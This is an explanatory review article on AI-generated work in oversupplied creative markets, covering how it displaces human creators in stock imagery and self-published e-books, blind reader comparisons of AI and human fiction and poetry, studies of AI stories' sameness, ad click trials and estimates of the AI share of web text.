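# AI-generated work in oversupplied creative markets: its quality and its effect on human creators

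## Displacement in markets that already have more work than buyers

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music or video from a short written instruction. Since 2022, when ChatGPT and the first popular image generators appeared, people have used it to make works for sale in creative markets such as stock photography, genre fiction, web articles and background music, which already held far more work than buyers could look at. Economists, courts and creators' organisations disagree about whether AI-made works match the quality of what people usually make for these markets. They also disagree about displacement, meaning a loss of sales, commissions, attention, income or output by human creators that AI-made work causes. The two questions are separate because poor works can take sales from better ones that buyers never reach, while excellent works may displace nothing if they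 attract new buyers.

### Saturated fields

A saturated field is a creative market with so many more works than buyers can examine that most sell little or nothing. Stock images are the clearest example. A stock-image site licenses photographs and illustrations to businesses, bloggers and journalists, who find them by typing a keyword. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest of these sites, which offers almost half a billion images and videos. They collected 3.3 million images under 1,841 narrow keywords and found that 73 per cent had never sold. They think most of the others sold only once, because buyers prefer pictures that nobody has used yet.

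Artists earn little even when their work sells. In Goldberg and Lam's example, a customer pays 30 dollars a month for ten pictures and the artist gets 33 per cent of the price of each, about one dollar. Customers pay a subscription and every picture costs the same, so an artist cannot win buyers by cutting the price. Contributors to Shutterstock, another large site, typically earn a royalty only when a customer licenses their work, according to the company's *Form 10-K* for 2024, its annual report to US regulators. Shutterstock's five highest earners together accounted for less than 3 per cent of downloads, so a few stars do not take most of the money there.

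AI has added to this surplus very quickly. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reports that AI images made up almost half of all images on the site by May 2025. That was more than 300 million images in three years, a number photographers took 20 years to reach. Digital Camera World's promotional article *How Adobe Stock AI Studio is helping brands build better image libraries* (2026) puts the site's whole stock, including video and audio, at nearly a billion items. As an indication of demand, Shutterstock (2026) reported 453 million paid downloads in 2025.

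The market for self-published e-books is saturated too. Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing lets anyone list a book at almost no cost, without an editor's approval. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, counted about ten million new e-books on Amazon between 2020 and 2025. They sampled 331,360 of these, with equal numbers from each category and month. In April 2026, 134,873 of the sampled books (41 per cent) had no sales rank, meaning they had no recent sales. The sampled books averaged 83 reader ratings, but more than half had none.

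These markets are oversupplied partly because nobody can tell beforehand which work will sell. Adding another work costs little and a hit can earn a lot, so people keep adding work while buyers' time stays about the same. A picture that has never sold has no sales to lose, so the losses from displacement must fall on the minority of works that do sell and on new works that would otherwise have sold.

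### What "as good" means

In a blind comparison, judges rate works without knowing who or what made them. If the judges are ordinary readers, the ratings measure how much a work pleases its likely audience, without any prejudice against machines. Editors, critics and writing teachers look for other things, such as originality, and may rank the same works quite differently. Economists often measure quality by usage instead, meaning how much people buy, read, play or rate a work after its release. Reimers and Waldfogel explicitly define quality as whatever induces people to buy books.

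Usage is a helpful measure because buyers spend their own money and time, but it reflects the price, the cover, the author's following and the months on sale as well as the appeal of the work. In Reimers and Waldfogel's data, books without detected AI text averaged about 82 ratings, against 6 for books with it, but the books without it include titles from 2020 to 2022, which had years longer to collect ratings. Their main estimates correct for age. To judge the image itself more directly, Goldberg and Lam trained a statistical model on images from before the site allowed AI images. The model predicts from an image's content and tags whether it will sell, and they use the prediction as a measure of quality. The measure is rough, since when given one image that sold and one that did not, the model ranks the one that sold higher about 72 per cent of the time.

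A result on one of these measures does not carry over to the others. Reimers and Waldfogel warn that commercial success and cultural importance are different.

To compare AI output with "average human production" is to compare it with the typical work on sale. A comparison with prize-winning novelists tests whether a chatbot matches the best human work, which almost nobody who sells e-books or stock pictures does. Comparing the best of fifty AI drafts with one ordinary human piece is the opposite mistake. The mean can also mislead because a few successes pull it up. In the Amazon sample the mean is 83 ratings, but hardly any of the books have about that many. The median, the work in the middle of the ranking, is closer to what "average human production" means.

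The typical work, however, is the wrong benchmark for displacement, because it would have sold almost nothing anyway. An AI book reduces human authors' income when someone buys it instead of a book that would otherwise have sold, and those books are well above the median.

### Substitution, crowding out and dilution

Substitution means that buyers choose an AI-made work where they would otherwise have chosen a human-made one. This can happen without any AI-made works being listed for sale. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which consumers either buy from one of two creators or pay a platform to generate a work on request, using an AI that may have been trained on those creators' work. When a customer switches to the generator, a creator loses a sale, but the number of works listed for sale does not grow, and the creators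 may well keep producing.

Crowding out means that human creators produce less, or leave a market, because AI-made work has entered it. This may happen before any buyer has switched to AI work. The site in Goldberg and Lam's study announced in December 2022 that it would admit AI images and began doing so about six months later. In the meantime, the number of artists uploading ordinary images fell. Some customers may already have been making pictures with AI tools elsewhere, but the site had no AI images to offer them. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) found that uploads to Pixiv, a Japanese site where illustrators post their art, fell most among people who draw the characters most heavily affected by the influx of AI images. This is evidence that human output was crowded out, but upload counts cannot show whether anyone bought less.

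Dilution occurs when the number of works grows faster than total spending or attention, so the return to each work falls. It can happen without AI and without driving creators out of the market. Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who were already active before generative AI became widely available released more books from 2024 on, even though the monthly number of new titles had roughly tripled.

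Suppose 1,000 human works earn 100,000 dollars a year in total, an average of 100 dollars each. Then 1,000 AI works arrive and take 12 per cent of spending. If buyers spend no more than before, the human works now earn 88,000 dollars, an average of 88 dollars each. That fall from 100 to 88 dollars measures the harm to human creators. The average over all 2,000 works falls further, to 50 dollars, but it exaggerates the harm because it would drop to 50 even if the AI works sold nothing and human creators lost no income.

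Growth in spending can make up the loss. The human works earn their 100,000 dollars again once total spending rises by 13.6 per cent, to about 113,600 dollars (100,000 / 0.88). More generally, if AI works take a share *s* of spending, total spending has to grow by *s*/(1 − *s*) to keep human income the same. It has to grow by 25 per cent if AI works take a fifth, and double if they take half.

The average per work can also recover simply because makers withdraw works. If they withdraw 120 of the 1,000 human works, the remaining 880 share 88,000 dollars and earn 100 each, as before, although total human income has fallen by 12,000 dollars. The average also doesn't show who bears the loss. If only 270 of the 1,000 human works sell, roughly the proportion on Goldberg and Lam's site, those 270 drop from about 370 dollars each to 326, while the other 730 lose nothing because they earned nothing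 before.

The 12 per cent figure is realistic. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a sample of self-published genre fiction on Amazon, books in which detection software flagged more than a quarter of the text as AI-written made up 20 per cent of titles and took 11.3 per cent of revenue. Total spending does not always grow enough to make up for the share that AI-generated work takes. Shutterstock's revenue from licensing content was 11 per cent lower in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, and its paid downloads were 14 per cent lower. Sales of non-AI work can fall even when total sales grow. In Goldberg's newer estimates for the marketplace he studied with Lam, total sales rose by 82 per cent but sales of non-AI images fell by 28 per cent (*Generative AI & Creative Goods*, 2026).

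### The quality gap and the cost advantage

Goldberg and Lam use two quantities to explain why the same technology might enlarge one market and empty another. The quality gap is the average value buyers place on AI-made works minus the value they place on human-made ones. The cost advantage is how much cheaper a work is to make with AI than without it.

In the model, each person can make one work, by hand or with AI, or stay out of the market. By assumption, the people with the highest costs for handwork have the lowest costs for AI, so AI brings in people who were not making anything before. All works sell at the same price. Buyers decide whether to visit the market, look at one work drawn at random, and buy it if they like it enough. Buyers are more likely to visit when the average work is better, and also when there are more works, because they like variety.

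As AI's cost advantage grows, AI makers first enter the market, then become the majority, and at the extreme every human maker leaves. AI works that buyers like better need a smaller cost advantage to enter. Total sales depend on both cost and quality. Where AI works are worse on average, the added variety may still attract enough buyers for sales to grow. Beyond a certain point, however, there is so much poor work that searching is no longer worthwhile, so buyers leave and the market shrinks. Goldberg and Lam call this congestion and note that a site's search tools can change the point at which it begins. Where AI works are better on average, sales grow. If AI's main advantage is low cost, so many works enter that each one's chance of a sale falls. If its main advantage is quality, the makers who remain sell more often, and the market is likely to move towards the complete exit of human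 makers.

In a worked example of the model, a market has 1,000 possible buyers and 1,000 possible makers. Of the makers, 400 are active, all working by hand, and each work pleases one visitor in four. The share of buyers who visit is the average chance of a sale plus a bonus for variety, here 0.1 times the share of makers who are active. That share is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29, so 290 buyers visit. The market then gains 400 AI works of differing appeal.

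| Works on offer | Visitors | Total sales | Sales of human works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 human works only | 290 | 73 | 73 |
| plus 400 AI works that please 1 visitor in 8 | 268 | 50 | 33 |
| plus 400 AI works that please 1 visitor in 4 | 330 | 83 | 41 |
| plus 400 AI works that please 3 visitors in 8 | 393 | 123 | 49 |

Weak AI works drive buyers away and shrink the market. Better ones enlarge it by up to two thirds, but human sales still fall. Oddly, human makers lose least when the AI works are best. This is partly because the number of AI works is held at 400, whereas in the full model better works would attract more AI makers. It is also because the model assumes that a visitor sees one work at random, so an AI picture can use up a visit but is never compared side by side with a human one. Real buyers scroll through a page of thumbnails, where a better AI picture would presumably take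 more sales from the human pictures beside it.

The framework also assumes one fixed price, so makers cannot compete by charging less. It leaves out buyers generating their own pictures, which Goldberg and Lam think is less likely on their site because customers come for reputable sourcing and clear copyright. Its human makers differ only in cost. Those who find handwork most expensive give it up first, but the model does not show whether they are the better or the worse artists. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) simulates a market in which makers differ in skill. In the simulation, AI takes the whole low end, human makers retreat to an expensive, complex niche, and the middle tier disappears. The model is tuned to conditions in late 2025, and its prediction needs testing against what human makers at each level earn.

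### Telling AI's effect from everything else

A fall in sales of human-made work after AI arrives does not prove that AI displaced it. Shutterstock's lower downloads could reflect AI, smaller advertising budgets or a rival's better offer, and the company attributes its drop in content revenue to weak recruitment of new customers.

The usual way around this is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. Suppose a site admits AI images under some search terms and bans them under others, and human-made pictures sell 1,000 times a month under each set. A year later they sell 700 times under the open terms and 900 under the closed ones. The closed terms lost 100 sales without any AI images, so the open terms would probably have lost 100 too, and AI accounts for the other 200. The method assumes that sales in the two groups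 would have moved in parallel without AI, which researchers check by looking at whether they did so beforehand. It also assumes that AI images don't affect the comparison group, even indirectly. If illustrators who give up on the open terms move to the closed ones and lift sales there from 900 to 950, the estimated loss becomes 250, which is 50 too high. Goldberg and Lam's study uses this design, and its comparison group is pictures of real brands, for which the site banned AI images.

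## Blind comparisons of AI and human fiction and poetry

Researchers and novelists have run blind comparisons of AI and human fiction and poetry since 2023, asking readers which passage they prefer or how good it is. The results depend heavily on who the readers are and who wrote the human passages.

### Imitating acclaimed authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 trained writers with three AI models. Nearly all the writers held or were studying for an MFA, the American master's degree in creative writing, at programmes such as the Iowa Writers' Workshop. They chose from a list of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, and wrote up to 450 words in the author's style. Their instructions contained 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the style, and a summary of a scene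 the author had written. They earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all leading models in 2024, received the same instructions. Each of the 150 human excerpts was then compared with one AI excerpt about the same scene.

In a second round the researchers used fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen texts. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors from the list as e-books and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o summarised each passage, and the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the summaries back into the passages. They left the passages used in the test out of the training data. Each of the 30 models wrote one excerpt, which was paired with each of the three human imitations of the same author, making 90 pairs.

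The judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated British and American readers from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. One task was to pick the better-written excerpt, and the other was to pick the one closer to the author's style, with the original passage alongside. Three writers and about 20 readers judged every pair on each task, for 10,920 judgements in all.

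| Judges and question | Prompted AI: odds ratio | Prompted AI: share choosing AI | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | Fine-tuned AI: share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, writing quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Experts, closeness to style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General readers, writing quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| General readers, closeness to style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

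An odds ratio here is the odds that a judge picks the AI excerpt divided by the odds that the judge picks the human one, so a ratio above 1 favours AI. If 70 per cent pick the AI text, its odds are 70/30, or 2.33, the human text's odds are 30/70, or 0.43, and the ratio is 5.4. Because every judge had to choose one of the two, the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds, which makes the preference look stronger than the vote shares do. The 16.65 in the table means that four readers in five chose the AI text.

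Experts chose the prompted models' prose only about one time in four. After fine-tuning, they strongly preferred the AI excerpts on style but only weakly on quality, where they chose them 58 per cent of the time (margin of error about 52 to 63 per cent).

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analysed the same contest with 131 general readers and counted each pair once, by majority vote. The experts preferred the human text for writing quality in 82.7 per cent of pairs when the models had only a prompt, and the AI text in 62 per cent after fine-tuning. Majority voting makes a preference look stronger. If each of three experts independently picks the human text a little under three quarters of the time, at least two of them will pick it about 83 per cent of the time.

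Chakrabarty and Dhillon overstate the result when they write that general readers consistently preferred AI writing. With prompted models, the AI text won 56 per cent of majority votes on quality, a split that chance could easily produce over 150 pairs, and the human text won 52.7 per cent of the votes on style. The larger panel of 516 establishes a small preference for the AI text on quality, at about 57 per cent, and confirms that these readers had no preference on style until fine-tuned models were used.

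The most likely reason the experts changed their minds is that fine-tuning removed habits they disliked. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, flagged 97 per cent of the prompted excerpts and only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, experts less often chose those that Pangram rated more likely to be AI-written. Chakrabarty and colleagues attributed about a sixth of that link to clichés, so most of what put the experts off was something else. Counts of AI-written books that rely on detectors will miss most text from models fine-tuned like these.

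The gains did not depend on how much an author had written. On quality, 28 of the 30 fine-tuned models won more than half of their judgements, and 21 won clearly. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, while the MFA writers would earn $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 covers only raw text, which someone would still have to steer and edit into a book.

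Several features of the design limit what the reversal proves. The human excerpts were MFA students' imitations of famous authors such as Margaret Atwood, and few writers imitate others for a living. The experiment left out the famous authors' own work because judges might have recognised it or found it online, so the results do not show that AI writes better than they do. The scenes came from published books, so the models did not have to generate their own. The fine-tuned half of the experiment used only 30 AI excerpts.

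### What general readers agree on

The general readers hardly agreed with one another. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. On the quality of the prompted excerpts, kappa was 0.41 for the experts and 0.08 for the general readers. Two general readers judging the same pair picked the same excerpt about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. With fine-tuned models, kappa rose to 0.67 for the experts but only to 0.12 for the general readers.

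This means that "57 per cent preferred AI" does not describe a shared public judgement that the AI text was better. Perhaps readers have firm but differing tastes, in which case human and AI stories could each keep an audience. Or perhaps most readers barely care which of two competent passages they get, and would choose differently on another day. Kappa measures agreement between people, so it cannot distinguish these explanations, but asking the same reader about the same pair twice would. Chakrabarty and colleagues favour the first explanation, and had expected general readers to agree less because their tastes vary. Indifference would be worse for authors in a saturated field, since the sale would then go to whichever book had the better price, cover or search ranking.

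The reasons judges wrote down are more consistent than their votes. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers praised text that flowed and was easy to follow. Experts wrote longer explanations, 126 words on average against 79, and discussed point of view, imagery and whether the emotion seemed earned. One general reader complained of unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist famous for very long sentences. Ease of reading favours AI in other experiments too. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, participants found the human text more readable in only about 30 per cent of pairs. Even trained writers may prefer easier text. In an interview afterwards, one of the 28 worried about having chosen the easier excerpt over the more unusual one.

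### Short stories and poems

Smithsonian Magazine reported on a 2024 experiment in which readers could not tell AI poems from human ones and preferred the AI poems. In the experiment, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, including rhythm and originality. A third were told that a chatbot had written the poems, a third that a person had, and the rest nothing, though everyone read a mixture of both. A plausible explanation for the preference is that the AI poems were simpler, and that people without much practice in reading poetry mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence.

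Most tests on short stories have been small. In *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, Farrell (2026) gave 20 people two stories by ChatGPT-4o and one by the celebrated Italian novelist Alberto Moravia. The AI stories scored slightly higher, but 20 readers and one human story are too few to draw firm conclusions from.

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University worked on a larger scale, with 1,682 participants and six stories, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). An earlier account of their work, *Bot or not*, describes a first study in which 1,498 adults each read one story, by a person or by ChatGPT, and rated the AI story as better and more absorbing. Reading a single story is closer to how people normally read than comparing two side by side. With so few stories, though, the result depends heavily on which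 human ones the researchers picked. People also gave higher marks to a story they believed a human had written.

In August 2025, the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran a public test comparing stories by GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, with stories by well-known authors. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that the test used eight stories of about 350 words, four by AI and four by the authors. The 964 voters could not reliably tell them apart and preferred the AI ones. Lawrence (2025) points out in *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)* that the authors in his test usually write long series and that AI does best at very short fiction.

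*AIs can beat human fiction writers*, a Thing of Things blog post about Lawrence's test, calls five of the eight stories atrocious, including the AI story that readers voted the best, and says the only competent one was by a human. Its harsher explanation for the vote is that most very short fiction is poor and readers don't much mind. That is one critic's opinion, but it matches the gap between experts and general readers in the MFA experiment.

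The largest test is a quiz that The New York Times published in March 2026. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 readers took it and 54 per cent preferred the AI passages. The newspaper gave Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, five passages by famous writers and asked it to write its own version of each, according to the forum post *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*. Readers split evenly over the passage from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian*. The overall lead is small, though with so many readers it is not due to chance. The readers chose to take part, some had probably read the originals, and Claude was working from the human author's idea.

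Critics have been less enthusiastic about stories that AI has to invent. The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest*, a first reaction to the contest's results, describes the work as "not slop" but not especially good, and adds that the same is true of much human fiction. ChatGPT rated the stories very highly.

### Average people and word lists

Few of these tests compare AI with ordinary people. Psychologists have made that comparison on a much larger scale with a simpler task, the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten words that are as different from each other as possible. Software estimates how far apart each pair is in meaning, based on which words appear near them in a huge body of text, and averages the distances into a score, usually between 35 and 95. "Shoes" and "soccer," for example, are closer in meaning than "rosemary" and "prickle."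 People who score high on the task also tend to score high on older creativity tests.

Early results favoured AI. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 outscored 96 per cent of people. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models released up to June 2025 with a far bigger sample of 100,000 people, balanced for age and sex. Several models beat the human average, but none beat the average of the top half. GPT-4, at its most favourable setting, outscored 72 per cent of the whole sample. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) attributes such contradictions to differences in method.

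The spread of scores may matter more than the average. Shen and Uzzi (2026), in *Human versus Machine Creativity*, compared about 10,000 people on four continents with 200,000 answers from AI models. Both averaged about 79, as HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026) reports, but people ranged from about 35 to 95 and the models only from 70 to 85. In random samples of 1,000 words from each, people used 577 different words and the models 181. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also found that GPT-4 repeated itself, with "microscope" in 70 per cent of its lists, while people's most common choice, "car", appeared in 1.4 per cent of theirs.

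In *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested 35 models with 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models did better on the word task, but the gains shrank as the models grew. The same was true when the models wrote film synopses.

A serious objection to using this test on AI is that no family of models beat randomly chosen words. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) drew nouns at random from a dictionary database and scored them in the same way, although with different software for measuring meaning. A test that random words can win does not measure creativity, which also requires that an idea fit its purpose. When Nakajima and colleagues asked models for varied words related to a given cue, smaller models often did best, while more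 advanced ones stayed closer to the cue and gave less novel words.

Software also scored the creative writing in Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' study, and no readers rated it. Human haikus and film synopses scored as more varied than GPT-4's on one measure, but the people who wrote them were probably skilled, and the models' synopses scored higher on a second measure of variety. These studies support the modest claim that a model's single answer is about as inventive as the average person's, but its answers resemble one another much more than people's do.

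### Average, trained and celebrated writers

None of these experiments compares AI with the typical self-published novelist. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that their contest is a conservative test, because a model that can compete with the best emerging writers must threaten average ones even more. That argument holds if skill runs along one scale, but it is less convincing for general readers, who like prose that is easy to follow. A practised romance or thriller writer may write such prose better than an MFA student imitating Wallace, and could be harder for AI to beat despite having less training.

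Still, the balance of evidence suggests that, for a few hundred words, general readers find AI prose at least as pleasing as an average writer's. They even slightly preferred it to the work of writers with more training than most people who publish. Against trained writers, the result depends on the judge and the model. Experts decisively rejected prompted models from 2024, but that result is out of date because those models are now several generations old. The newer models in later tests were judged only by general readers.

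There is least evidence on how AI compares with the best writers. The newspaper quiz compared AI with celebrated authors and found a near tie, but among readers who agree on little. Expert readers have judged AI much more harshly when the standard was high. In an older test that Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues describe, AI stories met creative-writing criteria three to ten times less often than stories by professionals.

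### Short excerpts and whole books

A novel of 100,000 words is more than 200 times as long as the excerpts in the MFA experiment. Over that length a writer has to keep the facts consistent, let characters change, introduce details that matter later and withhold information until the reader should know it. Chakrabarty and Dhillon concede that 450 words may not reflect plot, character development or structure. They chose that length partly because the models of the time could not keep a long narrative coherent, though they expected later models to do so. Lawrence says that AI fiction starts to fall apart as it gets longer. FlowingData (2026), commenting on the newspaper quiz, guessed that longer passages would favour human writers, for now.

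These are informed opinions, and no experiment here asked people to read two whole novels blind. A person can also generate a book scene by scene instead of in a single request, discarding what does not fit, and some companies sell software for this. The finished book then depends partly on that person's judgement, which excerpt tests do not measure.

Short excerpts can still help predict displacement, because someone browsing an online bookshop reads a description and perhaps the first few pages before buying. An AI novel with a good opening can take a sale from a human one even if it gets much worse in the middle. The weak middle would later affect ratings, returns and sales of the sequel.

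### The sameness of AI stories

One-on-one comparisons also don't show how similar AI stories are to each other. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) collected judgements of the similarity between stories from ten models and human stories from r/WritingPrompts, an online forum where amateurs write stories from prompts. The AI stories were consistently more alike than the human ones. Frontier models in particular converged on a generic plot that was close to individual human stories, but their stories lacked the variety of the human stories as a group. Telling a model what to avoid or making its word choice more random did little to reduce the similarity.

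*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) found that 88.3 per cent of 20,000 stories written by four current models contained at least one of 11 words, which were names, places and professions. The researchers could check whether the words came from the training data for one model, OLMo 3, because its developer publishes the data. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories used in its final stage of training, about 4 per cent, contained any of the 11 words. The researchers speculate that developers train models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which would push the models towards a few safe choices, but they did not test this.

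AI stories resemble one another in plot and structure as well as vocabulary. *StoryScope* (2026) reports that they spell out their moral, follow a single plot line and leave few loose ends, while human stories jump around in time and span more places. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) found that popular Chinese models all gave genre fiction much the same plot, in which a hero sets out, defeats an enemy and triumphs. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which AI assistance improved people's individual stories but made the collection as a whole less diverse.

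A paired test can't detect whether readers enjoy AI stories less as they become familiar. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a reader gets 10 units of enjoyment from each human story and 12 from the first AI story, but each further AI story gives 10 per cent less than the one before because it feels familiar. The first AI story would win a comparison with a human one, but the third would give only 9.7 units. Ten AI stories would give about 78 units in total, compared with 100 for ten human stories. The experiments measure enjoyment of the first AI story but not the decline over later ones.

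How much this sameness matters in a market depends on how many AI stories each person reads. Someone who buys an occasional e-book may never notice it. Heavy readers of one genre would tire of it first, although they read the genre partly because they know what to expect. Fine-tuning might help, since stories from 30 models, each trained on a different author, should vary more than 30 stories from one model. The sameness experiments provide little evidence on this, because they mostly used standard models with a prompt.

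Newer models still have recognisable house styles. According to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each correctly named the company behind 98 per cent of short stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. They were less accurate on texts by models that anyone can download and modify, which are also the easiest for self-publishers to fine-tune.

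## Advertisements and web articles judged by clicks and search rankings

Advertisements and web articles are easier to test than short stories because the people who pay for them mostly want clicks, which they can count. An advertiser can run two pictures for the same product and see which one gets more clicks, and a website owner can see how high Google ranks each page. These measures show whether AI work performs as well as what the advertiser or publisher would otherwise have used. Counts of AI-made ads and pages show how widely people use AI. Neither shows whether a writer or illustrator lost a job, because people also use cheap tools to make things they would never have paid anyone to make.

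### Pictures in live campaigns

The largest advantage for AI pictures comes from *The power of generative marketing* (Hartmann, Exner and Domdey, 2025). The study used seven image generators, including DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6, to make 10,320 images, and compared AI pictures with human-made ones. In a live campaign, an AI picture drew up to 50 per cent more clicks per showing than a human-made one. 121WATT, a digital marketing company, supported the research with money and expertise, according to its own summary, *Zusammenfassung* (2024). The 50 per cent figure is the best case, so it is weak evidence about the average AI picture.

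Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025), in *AI in disguise*, tried to measure the average by working with Taboola, a company that places ads on news sites such as MSN and USA Today. In July 2023 Taboola gave its English-language advertisers a free tool that made pictures from written requests, using the image generator Stable Diffusion 2. Advertisers often try several pictures in one campaign, so the researchers looked for "sibling" ads, which one advertiser had created on the same day for the same product, some with an AI picture and some with an uploaded one. They found 4,633 siblings from 202 advertisers, which appeared about 370 million times and drew 2.5 million clicks.

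Across all these ads, people clicked on AI pictures 0.76 per cent of the time and on human-made ones 0.65 per cent of the time. The advantage disappeared when the researchers compared each ad only with its siblings, probably because AI pictures were more common in campaigns that drew many clicks anyway. Among sibling ads, AI pictures got about 4 per cent fewer clicks, but the margin of error ran from 13 per cent fewer to 6 per cent more, so the data show no clear difference.

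Clicks on AI pictures varied widely around the average, depending on how artificial the pictures looked. Five online workers rated each picture on a scale from "definitely human-made" to "definitely AI-generated". At the human end of the scale, AI pictures got about 33 per cent more clicks than human-made ones. This lead shrank as pictures looked more artificial, disappeared slightly past the middle of the scale, and became a deficit of about 21 per cent at the AI end. The workers were often wrong about who had made a picture. They leaned towards AI in a quarter of their ratings of human-made pictures and in only 41 per cent of their ratings of AI pictures.

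The study did not randomly assign which pictures looked artificial, so a picture that looks machine-made may simply be a worse picture. Exner and colleagues controlled for features they could measure, such as colour and face size, but viewers notice much more. The human images were whatever advertisers had uploaded, which could have been stock photos or old product shots as easily as commissioned work. Taboola, which supplied the data, also had an interest in its own tool looking good. In campaigns aimed at purchases, the share of clicks that led to a sale did not differ significantly, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small loss or a sizeable gain.

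The tool is now old. In a 2026 presentation of the same work, Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues report that pictures from newer models still vary in how artificial they look, but the presentation's click data come from 2023. HackerNoon's *Surprising study reveals the right way to use visual AI in advertising* describes a more recent study by researchers at New York University and Emory University. In a field test, ads that a model had generated from scratch drew up to 19 per cent more clicks than ads by human experts, while using AI to modify an expert's ad did not work well. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reports that, in the same study, a label saying that AI had made the ad cut clicks by about 31 per cent. This study and the Taboola one both suggest that AI pictures do well as long as people don't think of them as AI.

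### Advertising copy

The evidence suggests that AI-written and human-written ad copy draw about the same number of clicks. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) describes a test in which people chose between ads written for particular personality types, and the AI-written ads took 51.14 per cent of clicks. The two human ads were the most and least popular, with 32 and 17 per cent of clicks, while the two AI ads got 26 and 25 per cent. Four ads is a very small sample, but the pattern is the same as in the word-list tests.

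*Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) reports a larger trial on the social network X, which compared ads made by teams of people with ads made by people working with an AI agent. The ads were shown to real users who did not know about the comparison. Over 20 days the ads appeared 4.9 million times and drew 7,546 clicks, with no significant difference between the two kinds of team in clicks, cost per click or viewing time. Ads with better text got more clicks whichever kind of team wrote them. An AI model rated the human-AI teams' ads as equal or better, which did not surprise the researchers because OpenAI's GPT-4o had helped make those ads.

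Marketers were getting similar results before ChatGPT. *Supporting Content Marketing with Natural Language Generation* (2021) found that text drafted by software for search engines, under human supervision, could be as effective as traditionally written text and take far less time and money.

### The AI share of the web

Estimates of the share of the web written by AI range from 10 to 50 per cent, mainly because researchers count different things. Most researchers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that regularly copies a large part of the public web.

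The highest figure comes from Graphite, a marketing agency. Its *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) ran 55,400 English articles and listicles from the archive through three commercial detectors and found that about half of those published since early 2025 were mainly AI-written. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) instead sampled newly published websites from the Internet Archive. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Pew Research Center, 2026) and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) looked at pages of any age that were on the web at a given date. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole sites and counted only those where AI had written nearly all of the informational text.

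| Source | What they counted | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English articles, mainly AI-written | Early 2026 | 50% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, wholly or partly AI-written | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age, in all languages | August 2026 | 24% |
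| He and Govindan | English sites with almost entirely AI text | January to July 2026 | 20.9% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |

The two estimates for pages of any age are hard to reconcile. Among English-only pages, Visokay and colleagues put the share at 33 per cent, over three times Pew's figure from a month earlier, although both used the same free version of the Pangram detector. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, removed menus and similar clutter before testing, and corrected for the detector's mistakes. Those choices probably explain much of the gap, but perhaps not all of it.

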